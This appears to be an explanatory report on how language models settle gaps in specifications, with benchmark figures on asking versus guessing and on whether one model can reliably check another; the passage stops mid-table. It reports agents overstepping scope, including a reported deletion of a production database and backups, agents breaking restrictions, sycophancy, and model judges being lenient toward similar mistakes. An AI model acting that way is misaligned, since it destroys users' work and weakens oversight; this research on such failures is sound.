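# How frontier language models fill gaps in specifications, and what this means for using one model to check another

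## Gaps in specifications and what a model can do with them

Large language models produce text, including program code, in reply to written instructions. The most capable ones at any given time, called frontier models, come from a small number of developers. Models from one developer that share a line of training form a family, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen. People use them to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, check what other models have written. A model's specification is whatever describes what the user wants, from a one-line question to a long requirements document. Most specifications leave something out, and how the model settles the missing point determines whether users get what they had in mind.

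### The largest value in a mixed list

A small example comes from MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mostly Basic Python Problems (mbpp)*, it has around 1,000 crowd-sourced exercises for entry-level programmers, each with a description, a solution and three automated tests. Task 294 asks for a function that returns the maximum value in a heterogeneous list, which mixes integers, floats (numbers with a decimal point) and strings (text).

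A maximum presupposes that the items are comparable, as Simpson observed in *Function to determine list max without itertools* (2019), a post to a Python mailing list. The number 7.5 and the word "pear" are not. So take a list that contains 3, 7.5, 5, "apple" and "pear". A competent programmer could defend any of these results:

- 5, the largest integer;
- 7.5, the largest number of either type;
- "pear", the last string in alphabetical order;
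- an error, because a list like this has no maximum.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave the task to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, as part of a larger experiment on whether repeated runs of a model disagree. The model repeatedly wrote a function for the largest number, but the tests accept only the largest integer. A user who reran the request as a check would have got the same failing program.

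The model's choice was probably not a bad one. The tutorial site w3resource has a *Python* exercise that is nearly identical to the task. Its solution keeps only the integers, and its sample list has no floats, so the largest integer and the largest number are both 5 and nobody would notice that the two readings differ. The exercise has no known connection to task 294, but it shows how such a gap can open when an author thinks only of whole numbers and words, and a decimal turns up later. Richter and Papadakis ran their experiments on a 378-task edition of MBPP, which EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, lists as stricter than the original. They take the benchmark's tests as the definition of what the author intended. Researchers need some rule like this, but here the tests may preserve an oversight, so it is safer to say that the model failed the tests than that it misjudged what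 a person wanted.

### What counts as underspecified

Richter and Papadakis put the idea formally. For a task description *d*, let *I(d)* be the set of programs that are feasible interpretations of it, and let *P\** be the program the author has in mind. The description is underspecified when the set has several members and the intended program is one of them:

*I(d)* = {*P*₁, *P*₂, …}, with *P\** ∈ *I(d)*

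Two programs reflect different readings of a specification only if they behave differently. Functions that return the same output for every test input count as one reading, even if their code is different. For specifications in general, the difference must also matter to the person who wrote the specification. Variable names, for example, rarely matter. A gap is a point that the specification leaves open and that the model must settle to proceed.

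By definition, every member of the set is compatible with the text, so a model that picks the wrong one has not misread the text. The information that singles out *P\** has to come from elsewhere, such as convention, context or the user.

Requirements engineers distinguish several kinds of flaws in descriptions. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rewrite benchmark tasks to introduce each of the most common flaws. Task 10 of MBPP, for example, was originally to find the *n* smallest items in a dataset.

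| Kind | Definition | Task 10 after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | The wording has more than one interpretation | Select the smallest of a data group (one item, or several?) |
| Incomplete | The description omits behaviour for some inputs or situations | Get items from a dataset |
| Contradictory | Some of its statements conflict | Get the *n* smallest items, but return one item only |

These categories can overlap. Richter and Papadakis class task 294 as ambiguous, but it could also be called incomplete, since it lacks a rule for floats. Contradictory descriptions fit the formal definition less well than the others, because no program satisfies every statement in them, and each "reading" is a decision about which statement to drop. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, Larbi and colleagues found that GPT-4's first attempt passed the tests 73.8% of the time with the original descriptions,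 45.1% with incomplete ones, 34.8% with ambiguous ones and 6.7% with contradictory ones. The tests stayed the same, so a model that followed the new half of a contradictory sentence failed, and the 6.7% has little to do with programming skill. The order of the other two kinds depends on the benchmark. On MBPP, GPT-4 did worse with incomplete descriptions (10.4%) than with ambiguous ones (15.6%), which Larbi and colleagues attribute to MBPP's reliance on explicitly defined operations.

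Ordinary questions have gaps too. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) sorts ambiguous factual questions by what is missing. "Who was the president?" lacks a year. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The start date of a television series depends on the country.

A specification includes any examples that come with it, and one example can close a gap. Task 102 of MBPP is to write a function that converts snake case (words joined by underscores) to camel case. Many programmers would write "pythonProgram", with a lowercase first letter. The copy of the task in Hugging Face's *Eval* collection includes a sample test whose expected output is "PythonProgram", so the first letter must be a capital. Task 7 is to find all words of at least four characters in a string, and Richter and Papadakis class it as incomplete. Its sample sentence contains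 no punctuation, so a programmer still has to decide whether a comma counts as part of the word before it.

Gaps are common even in material that researchers have curated. *SpecFix*, a tool that repairs ambiguous descriptions, found actionable ambiguity in 43.58% of the benchmark descriptions its developers examined, a figure cited in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026). Adding detail only partly solves the problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that putting all the requirements into a single prompt lowered performance, because the models had trouble following long and complex instructions. Less precise descriptions can even help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* analyses 47 problems on which they consistently led to better code. People will therefore keep giving models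 incomplete instructions, and it matters what the models do with them.

### What a model can do at a gap

With task 294 in front of it, a model has these options, some of which it can combine:

- ask whether floats count, before it writes anything (a clarifying question);
- write the largest-number function and tell the user that it has counted floats;
- supply several versions, one for each plausible reading;
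- decline to write code until the user supplies the missing rule;
- write the largest-number function and hand it over as though the description had settled the matter (a silent assumption).

The best option depends on the task and the gap. A question requires a reply from the user, and it works only if the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and permissions, can pass it on. In an overnight run, there may be nobody to answer. Listing the readings suits short factual questions. In the sample that Su and Cardie used, 575 ambiguous questions split into 2,460 specific ones, about 4.3 each, which fits in a paragraph. Listing suits software much less, because a program with ten independent gaps and two ways to settle each has 1,024 versions. For trivial gaps, such as variable names, most users want the model to make a silent assumption, since being asked is a nuisance. Silent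 assumptions do more harm when they concern something the user cares about, because nothing prompts the user to check them.

Researchers do not always separate these options. Su and Cardie had a judge model label each reply as a direct answer, a clarifying question or a refusal, and a reply could have more than one label. A reply that answers and also states its assumption would presumably count as a direct answer, so the rate of direct answers would only set an upper limit on how often models make silent assumptions. Su and Cardie also usefully distinguish recognising a gap from acting on it. A model that proceeds without comment may have missed the gap, or it may be able to identify the gap when asked.

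### Guessing, sounding sure and pleasing

Complaints about models that "just assume things" tend to run together three properties.

Guessing means filling a gap without finding out what the user wants. It can go well, as in the experiment with 60 requirements, where the models often met requirements that the prompt had left out. However, *What Prompts Don't Say* reports that they did so inconsistently and that this behaviour was more likely to degrade when the developer updated the model.

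A model's output can appear confident through its wording, any probability the model attaches to it, or its consistency across repeated runs. Code has no tone of voice, so consistency is the main sign of confidence there. Output can be confident in this sense and still be wrong, as the repeated failures on task 294 show.

A model that fills a gap by guessing what would please the user slants its answer toward what the user wants to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user even when that makes the model's answers less accurate.

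Guessing to fill a gap, sounding sure and trying to please the user can each occur without the others. A model that writes "I have counted floats, but you may have meant integers only" has guessed without sounding sure. A model that gives a firm wrong answer to a complete arithmetic question sounds sure, but had no gap to fill. A model that hesitantly drops a correct answer because the user seemed unhappy with it is trying to please, without sounding sure and again with no gap in the question. Task 294 is evidence of guessing and of sameness across runs, but not of sycophancy, since nothing in the description hints at which result the user would prefer.

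### How developers train the models

A model's default behaviour at a gap comes from its training, whether or not the developer planned it. Training has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing and code. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. The developer then fine-tunes it on instructions paired with good replies, so that it learns to reply in the same way. In training on human preferences, people compare or rate alternative replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind the raters prefer. Su and Cardie describe the target as responses that human annotators rate as helpful and useful. In reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, a program marks the model's attempts at tasks such as writing code that comes with tests or solving mathematics problems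 with known answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Developers mix and repeat these stages in different ways, and they publish only part of what they do.

### Three claims

The worry about letting one model check another rests on a chain of claims:

1. Current frontier models tend to fill gaps with confident, agreeable assumptions.
2. Models from different developers do this in similar ways, because their developers train them in similar ways.
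3. One model is therefore a weak check on another.

Each of these can be true without the next. Suppose that a Claude, a GPT and a Qwen model all fill the gap in task 294 without saying so, but the first model's function returns the largest number, the second's returns the largest integer and the third's returns an error. All three models share the habit of filling gaps silently, but they interpret the task differently. A second model is a good check here because it guesses differently, and anyone who runs the three functions on a list containing 7.5 will discover the gap within seconds.

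If all three programs instead return the largest number, comparing them won't reveal the gap in the description. A reviewer model, one that judges or looks for faults in another model's work, might still catch it, because reviewing is a different task from writing. When asked to list what the description leaves open, it may name the floats, which it would have overlooked when writing the program. Su and Cardie found a similar difference in ten older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the models recognised many ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but otherwise answered almost all of them directly.

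The third claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to the second. A reviewer that sees only the description and the code has no access to *P\** either, so even one trained completely differently could be unable to tell that task 294's author wanted integers.

Evidence for the second claim needs care, because most studies of similarity between models count correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than their separate error rates would predict. If two models both get a difficult sum wrong, they have failed an unambiguous question with one right answer. They might still interpret a specification differently and disagree about whether 7.5 belongs in the list.

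## Three views of confident gap-filling

Researchers and developers disagree about how much of that chain of claims is true. On one view, all of it is: models share a trained habit of confident guessing, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right. On a second view, filling gaps is ordinary competence, and developers choose how often their models ask questions. On a third view, models do resemble each other, but this doesn't make one a poor check on another. These views don't belong to distinct groups, and someone could easily hold the second and third together.

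### A shared habit of guessing

No single paper makes the whole of the first argument. Its parts come from Su and Cardie's work on ambiguous questions and from two studies of shared errors, one by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the other by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Put together, it runs like this:

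1. Developers train models towards replies that human raters find helpful, and a complete answer usually looks more helpful than a question.
2. Models therefore answer at a gap even when they are able to recognise it.
3. The leading developers use similar data and methods, so their models tend to settle the same gap in the same way.
4. The resemblance grows as models become more capable.
5. A model that judges another's work relies on what it would have answered itself, so it tends to pass the mistakes it shares.
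6. When two models agree on a reading, then, the second adds little to what the user had already learned from the first.

Su and Cardie's results support the second premise. A lack of ability would not explain them, so "habit" is a fair word. The link to human raters is a plausible explanation, but others are possible.

The fourth premise strengthens the argument considerably because it implies that better models will not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, on a measure that adjusts for accuracy. They add that capable models' mistakes are harder to spot, so people may rely more on model checkers while those checkers are becoming more alike. Kim and colleagues found the same trend after adjusting for shared developers and similar sizes. On one leaderboard, when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong answer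 about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Both groups also found that model judges were too generous to models that made mistakes similar to their own, which supports the fifth premise.

The third premise is the weakest, at least as a claim about gaps, because most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with one right answer. The task most like filling a gap comes from Kim and colleagues, who had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, which people can reasonably disagree about. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ones in the same direction on the same resume-job pairs. This gives the premise some support, but scoring a resume is still fairly different from choosing between two readings of a specification.

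To see why the similarity would matter, suppose 100 descriptions each have two possible readings, and two models each choose the wrong reading for 20 of them.

| Descriptions both models misread | Disagreements | Agreements | Agreements on the right reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (independent errors) | 32 | 68 | 94% |
| 12 (partly shared errors) | 16 | 84 | 86% |
| 20 (identical errors) | 0 | 100 | 80% |

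A user who trusts one model is right 80% of the time. Agreement from an independent second model would raise that to 94%, but agreement from a model that shares 12 of the first model's 20 mistakes per 100 answers would raise it only to 86%. A user who doesn't know about the shared mistakes will expect one in 17 agreed answers to be wrong, when the true figure is one in seven.

### Filling gaps as competent inference

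People leave things out of instructions because they expect the listener to supply them. A customer who orders a bookshelf doesn't specify that it should stand upright, and a carpenter who asked would seem odd. A model can likewise infer most of what a user wants from conventions, the surrounding files and the evident reason for the request. On this view, the largest-number function for task 294 rested on a sound inference but happened to be checked against unusual tests.

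Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, go further and argue that a model should treat an instruction as evidence of what the task requires. In their example, a checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks a coding agent (a model that can read and edit files and run programs) to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user doesn't know this, so asking them would not help much, and the agent has to read the logs. In 100 recorded sessions between users and agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of the opening instructions lacked requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself.

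Current models are bad at this. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, each with five requirements that an agent could discover by investigating the project. The success rates of eight frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from July 2026, fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when they received a partial instruction instead of the full specification. The models usually failed because they didn't use the available evidence. They fixed the case the user had reported but missed the rule behind it, or never opened the record that would have answered the question.

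The size of that fall is partly due to the severe test design. The opening instructions covered none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks and never more than two, and a submission succeeded only if it met all five. Liu and colleagues also found that models told to treat the instruction as evidence scored 16 to 34 points higher than models told to follow it literally. Prompting can therefore change part of the behaviour, as the second view predicts, but even with the better prompt the models scored well below their results with full specifications.

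### How often models meet requirements nobody stated

*What Prompts Don't Say*, by a group at Carnegie Mellon University, offers more favourable evidence for the second view. It uses 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. The group collected these from prompts found online, suggestions by GPT-4o and GPT-4o's analysis of what smaller models had got wrong, and kept only those that at least one of three human annotators thought important.

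The group arranged each task's 20 requirements in a cycle and wrote prompts that each contained ten consecutive ones, so every requirement was included in half of the prompts and withheld from the other half. A script or a judge model checked each output against all 20 requirements, including the withheld ones. On a sample that the group checked by hand, the judge models agreed with people 95.6% of the time. The group tested Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, all from 2024 or early 2025.

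In 41.1% of cases, a model met a withheld requirement more than 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Models also met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing developer prompts without being told to, which suggests that developers write many instructions for things the model would have done anyway.

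Adding requirements to a prompt can make models less likely to meet each one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 at once, GPT-4o averaged 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. When the group used an automatic search to decide which requirements to leave out, Llama's overall accuracy rose by 3.8% and the prompts shrank by more than 40%. People who hold the second view would see this as a good reason to leave gaps on purpose.

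The same experiment also supplies the best evidence against the view. Whether a model met a withheld requirement depended on which other requirements were in the prompt, and results varied across prompts more than twice as much for withheld requirements as for stated ones. When the group controlled for requirements that conflict with one another, the standard deviation was 7.9% for withheld requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. Across versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of withheld requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text from the same prompts.

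A travel agent who mentions visas because the customer needs one will still mention them if an unrelated line in the request changes. The models' behaviour looks more like a set of default habits, some of which match what people want. The group attributes the good results on format to training after pretraining, which builds widely wanted features into a model's normal way of writing. Meeting a requirement by default is still useful, but it doesn't show that the model worked out what this user needed. The 41.1% may also make the models look somewhat better than they are, since GPT-4o helped to propose the requirements and was one of the models tested. The figure also doesn't cover cases where a guess would exclude another reasonable reading. An answer can include both a summary and a visa warning, but a function has to return one maximum, so choosing between integers and floats excludes one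 reading.

### When a question is worth asking

Whether a model guesses too much depends on how much it ought to guess. A simple standard compares expected costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model's guess is right, *L* the cost of a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, all costs in the same units. A guess costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. If a question always brings the right answer, it costs *c* and nothing more, so the model should ask when

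(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrong guess causes 30 minutes of rework for the user (*L*) and a question takes two minutes to answer (*c*). If the guess has a 0.90 chance of being right, guessing causes three minutes of rework on average, so asking is better. At 0.97 the average falls to 0.9 minutes, and guessing is better. The two options take the same time on average when the chance of being right is *p* = 1 − *c*/*L*, which is about 0.93 here.

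No single rate of asking suits every product, because *L* and *c* vary so much. In an overnight run, a question may hold up the work for hours until somebody reads it. If a wrong guess would delete a week of work (about 2,400 minutes), a two-minute question is worth asking unless the model is more than 99.9% likely to be right.

The rule leaves out some options. In the payment example, the user cannot supply the answer, so asking takes two minutes without reducing the risk. A model can also guess and say so. If a line at the top of the reply lets the user correct a wrong guess in five minutes instead of 30, the average time lost at *p* = 0.90 falls to half a minute plus the time it takes to read the line, which is less than asking takes.

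A harder problem is that the model has to estimate *p*. A model that estimates 0.97 when the true figure is 0.90 will guess when it should have asked, and nothing in the output will show the mistake. Someone can therefore accept the rule, and with it most of the second view, and still think that current models guess too much because they overestimate *p*.

Small risks also add up. Suppose that a task has ten independent gaps and the model guesses each one correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all ten guesses are right is

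0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

With the same figures as before, the model should guess at every one of these gaps under the rule, since each guess loses 1.5 minutes on average and each question takes two. Yet about four in ten finished programs will contain at least one wrong guess. The ten guesses together lose 15 minutes on average, so if the user could answer all ten questions in one message in six minutes, the model should send that message. The model would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each gap to have a 95% chance of getting everything right without asking. Real gaps are often not independent, because one misunderstanding about the purpose of a program can cause several wrong guesses. For the same accuracy at each gap, this means that more programs are entirely right and the rest contain more wrong guesses.

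### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of the February 2025 edition with the authority level of each. The rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" was a guideline, which is the lowest level. According to the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default. The February edition's rule against sycophancy was at user level, so it was harder to override than the rule about assumptions and questions.

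The October edition treats misunderstood tasks as a safety risk. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask "as appropriate", which is close to the cost rule but without the numbers.

For agents, OpenAI emphasizes limiting the damage from a wrong guess. A September 2025 entry in its *Model Release Notes* describes a principle that an agent may take only the actions the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. The agent should also prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that OpenAI expects agents to fill in details autonomously while controlling side effects. In terms of the rule, OpenAI wants its models to keep *L* low enough to justify guessing. The company's summary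 of the August 2026 edition mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises and a new section on capabilities and limits, but no change in when to ask.

Commercial motives are also visible. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it promised results "with less back and forth". The model could also show a plan at the start so the user could correct its course while it worked. The plan gives the user some of the benefit of being asked a question without making the model wait for a reply.

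These documents support the claim that asking is a design choice, since OpenAI plainly makes one. They are weaker evidence of how the models behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Someone who holds the first view could accept all of this. If every developer concludes that customers dislike questions, their models will all tend to guess, and it won't matter much to the user that each company chose this deliberately.

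### Useful without being independent

The third view objects to the argument's last step, which infers that one model is useless for checking another because the two are similar. Les Hatton made this objection about human-written software, where separately written versions of a program also share faults, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus make it about coding agents. They argue that a check has to be worth more than it costs, which it can be without being independent.

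The middle row of the earlier table shows how. The two models there share 12 of their 20 misreadings and disagree on 16 descriptions. The first model was wrong in eight of those 16. If a user takes two minutes to settle each disagreement, the check takes 32 minutes and avoids eight wrong guesses. Each wrong guess would have taken 30 minutes to rework, so the check saves 240 minutes. An independent second model would have exposed 16 of the first model's errors, so the similarity between the models halves the number caught. Even so, the check saves more than seven times as many minutes as the user spends on it, not counting the cost of running the second model.

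Kim and colleagues conclude that using several models is "not a panacea", and a defender of the third view can agree. If two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, they give different answers the other 40%, and a user who compares them will see that something is wrong. The work of Goel and colleagues also helps in practice, because a team that can measure how similar two models are can choose a checker that differs more from the writer.

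How the user treats agreement between the models matters just as much. In the example, 12 of the 20 misreadings survive the comparison, and each now has two models agreeing on it. A team that uses the second model to find points worth a closer look benefits from the comparison. But if the team's own review used to catch ten of the misreadings, and the team drops that review because a second model is cheaper, it now catches eight instead of ten.

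### What would settle the disagreement

How often models ask for clarification is the most direct evidence for deciding between the first two views. If models ask more when a wrong guess would have serious consequences, and products differ clearly in how often their models ask, then the behaviour depends on the stakes and on product design, which supports the second view. If models guess at about the same rate whatever the stakes, and keep guessing after a prompt tells them to ask, the first view describes them better.

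The second view also requires that models can tell, at least roughly, when their guesses are likely to be wrong. If a model guesses well on average but sounds equally sure of its good and bad guesses, the user can't apply the cost rule. Guesses that lean towards what the user seems to want to hear would also count against this view, because competent inference aims at what the user needs.

The right experiment to test whether model families fill gaps alike would give several families the same underspecified tasks, group the resulting programs by behaviour and count how often two families chose the same reading. It would need a human comparison, because programmers share conventions too, and two of them can both write the largest-number function without sharing a defect. If the first view is correct, model families will agree more often than separate people do, particularly on readings that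 the user did not intend. If the families vary as much as people do, the view's third premise fails, even if the models make many of the same exam mistakes.

The third view depends on how many misreadings a second model exposes, and at what cost. Any test of it should include cheaper checks, such as running the first model again or asking it to list its assumptions. There is little reason to pay for a model from another family if it finds hardly anything that these checks miss. If it finds a large share of the misreadings, all that remains of the first view is a warning against treating agreement as proof.

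## How often current models ask and how often they guess

### Ambiguous questions in a chat

The ten models that Su and Cardie tested answered almost every ambiguous question directly. The test used 1,000 questions, 425 of them clear and the rest ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a dataset whose annotators marked whether each question had several possible answers. Each model received every question twice, once with Wikipedia passages and once without, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, labelled the replies. For most of the models, more than 95% of the replies contained an answer. None of the six GPT models asked for clarification more than 0.7% of the time when given an ambiguous question without passages. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, 4.9% of the time without passages and 2.4% with them.

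Su and Cardie sum up their results as "knowing but not showing". When a separate prompt asked for a judgement, most of the models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous questions, but also called many of the clear ones ambiguous. The table gives percentages for six of the models when they saw only the question.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
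|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

A model that called every question ambiguous would score 100% in the first column, so the difference between the first two columns is a better measure of whether a model can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. That difference is only 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-14B, and about 24 points each for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The latter two still hardly ever asked, so they recognise ambiguity more often than they act on it, though the gap is much smaller than a comparison of 75.5% with 0.3% suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more than the others, but slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

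The test's design may have caused some of the false alarms. A question counted as clear if it had only one interpretation given the retrieved passages, but the models in the table did not see those passages. When GPT-4o did see them, its false alarms fell from 62% to 36%, although it also recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions (62% instead of 80%). The judging prompt also listed typical sources of ambiguity, such as different time periods, which may have encouraged models to find ambiguity.

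The low rates of asking also have a simple explanation, because the prompt told the models to answer the question. The labels are also too rough to measure such small rates well. GPT-5-nano labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal. At least 99.2% should therefore also have had the label for an answer and nothing else, but only 91.7% did. Finally, the models are old. The newest GPT model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and the Claude versions are uncertain because the main text names Claude 3.5 but an appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models.

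### Agents that act on a guess

A wrong guess can do more damage when the model is an agent that can change things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company whose system car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it deleted the production database and its backups. The user had meant the agent to stay within staging, but nothing in the instruction enforced that.

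To measure how often agents make this kind of mistake, Ji and colleagues built 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are to delete stale branches of a code repository or roll back a faulty release. The group based each one on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. They wrote a fully explicit instruction and then varied it in three ways:

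- how clearly it states the intended action (four levels);
- how precisely it identifies the target (four levels);
- how much damage a mistake would do (two levels).

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts. All versions of a task used the same environment and differed only in wording. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required.

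The experiment covered three models in three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Harness and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs that acted | Asked | Refused or only planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 | 12.6 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 | 28.2 |
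| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 | 7.0 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 | 18.8 |

The paper's abstract states that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but that range covers only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, 27.0–46.3% ended with an unwanted change. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest overall rate because it acted most often. When they did act, the Claude and DeepSeek models were about equally likely to cross a boundary.

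Neither range describes everyday use, because the result depends heavily on the mix of prompts, and only a quarter of these prompts named a unique target. For those prompts, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". At that lower success rate, asking is worthwhile whenever a wrong action would be more than about 1.1 times as bad as having to ask. The scoring also accepts only one safe action per task, so an agent could lose credit for a sensible alternative.

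For newer models, the best source is *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which adapts 48 tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting permissions on a directory. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do are vague or missing. The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna, and three Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Each model ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. GPT-5.5 identified the runs that included a request for clarification, and the researchers checked its labels.

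On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 13.8% of runs on average. They asked most often when the goal was missing, in 31.8% of runs, which is still low given how little some of those requests contain. For example, when the task is to count the lines in a file, the version with the missing goal names the file and lists things the agent must leave alone, but omits what to do with the file.

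An agent that doesn't ask may stop instead of guessing. Huang and colleagues examined 141 runs of GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness in which the goal was missing. In 112 of them, the agent left the work unfinished without breaking any restriction, and it asked a question in only 55 of those. The last column of the table above shows something similar for Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode, which often ended with a plan or a dry run. An agent that stops without asking gives the user neither a result nor an explanation of what it needs, but at least it has not built the wrong thing.

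### Which gaps prompt a question

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, agents asked more often as the reference to the target became vaguer. Vagueness about the intended action had a less regular effect. In Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs when the action was fully explicit and in 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, but in 49.6% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent with an unclear target can look up the candidates and ask which one the user means, but has no such list to choose from when the purpose is unclear.

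The potential damage had little effect on whether agents acted or asked. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the wording placed an operation on a contained system, and in 64.0% when it placed the operation on a shared or production system. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked slightly more often in the shared or production case, in 47.1% of runs compared with 42.0%. Agents exceeded the intended scope most often in tasks where a mistake would spread furthest. The rate was 77.2% in infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with at most 37.6% in tasks outside the running system, such as editing a repository or cleaning up build files.

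This counts against the idea that models weigh the stakes, but the test is fairly weak. It used only two levels of damage, and only the wording changed between them, so an agent that looked around would have found the same files and services in both cases.

It also matters whether a detail is missing or merely vague. These are the shares of runs in which the agents of Huang and colleagues asked for clarification:

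| What the request leaves open | Vague (%) | Missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2 | 31.8 |
| Context | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Constraints | 5.8 | 4.9 |

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing from removing details from tasks in different ways. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas a deleted detail could be easier to notice. This makes sense because a vague phrase takes the place of the missing detail, so the request still reads as complete. "Maximum value" in the MBPP list task is an example. People who write specifications overlook such gaps for the same reason, so vague wording is probably more typical of real requests than a missing goal.

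Agents hardly ever asked about constraints, but some had little reason to. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to find times for a customer meeting. The complete version forbids two tools that expose private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints drops the ban, describes both tools as intended for this task, and invites the agent to use whatever validation material looks useful. An agent that opens them breaks a rule it could not have known about. With constraints missing, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks and broke at least one restriction in every task they completed. This is a good reason for users to write their restrictions down, but it doesn't show that the agents were reckless.

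### The same model in different harnesses

The harness can change how often a model asks. On the same tasks, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and in 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action, but they did not test this. The difference was much smaller for Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode. The model also matters, since DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked in OpenCode.

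Huang and colleagues tested every combination of five models and four harnesses. The table shows how often each combination asked, as a percentage of runs on the incomplete tasks.

| Model | Codex | NanoBot | NullClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12.6 | 9.5 | 33.0 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.9 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 3.0 |
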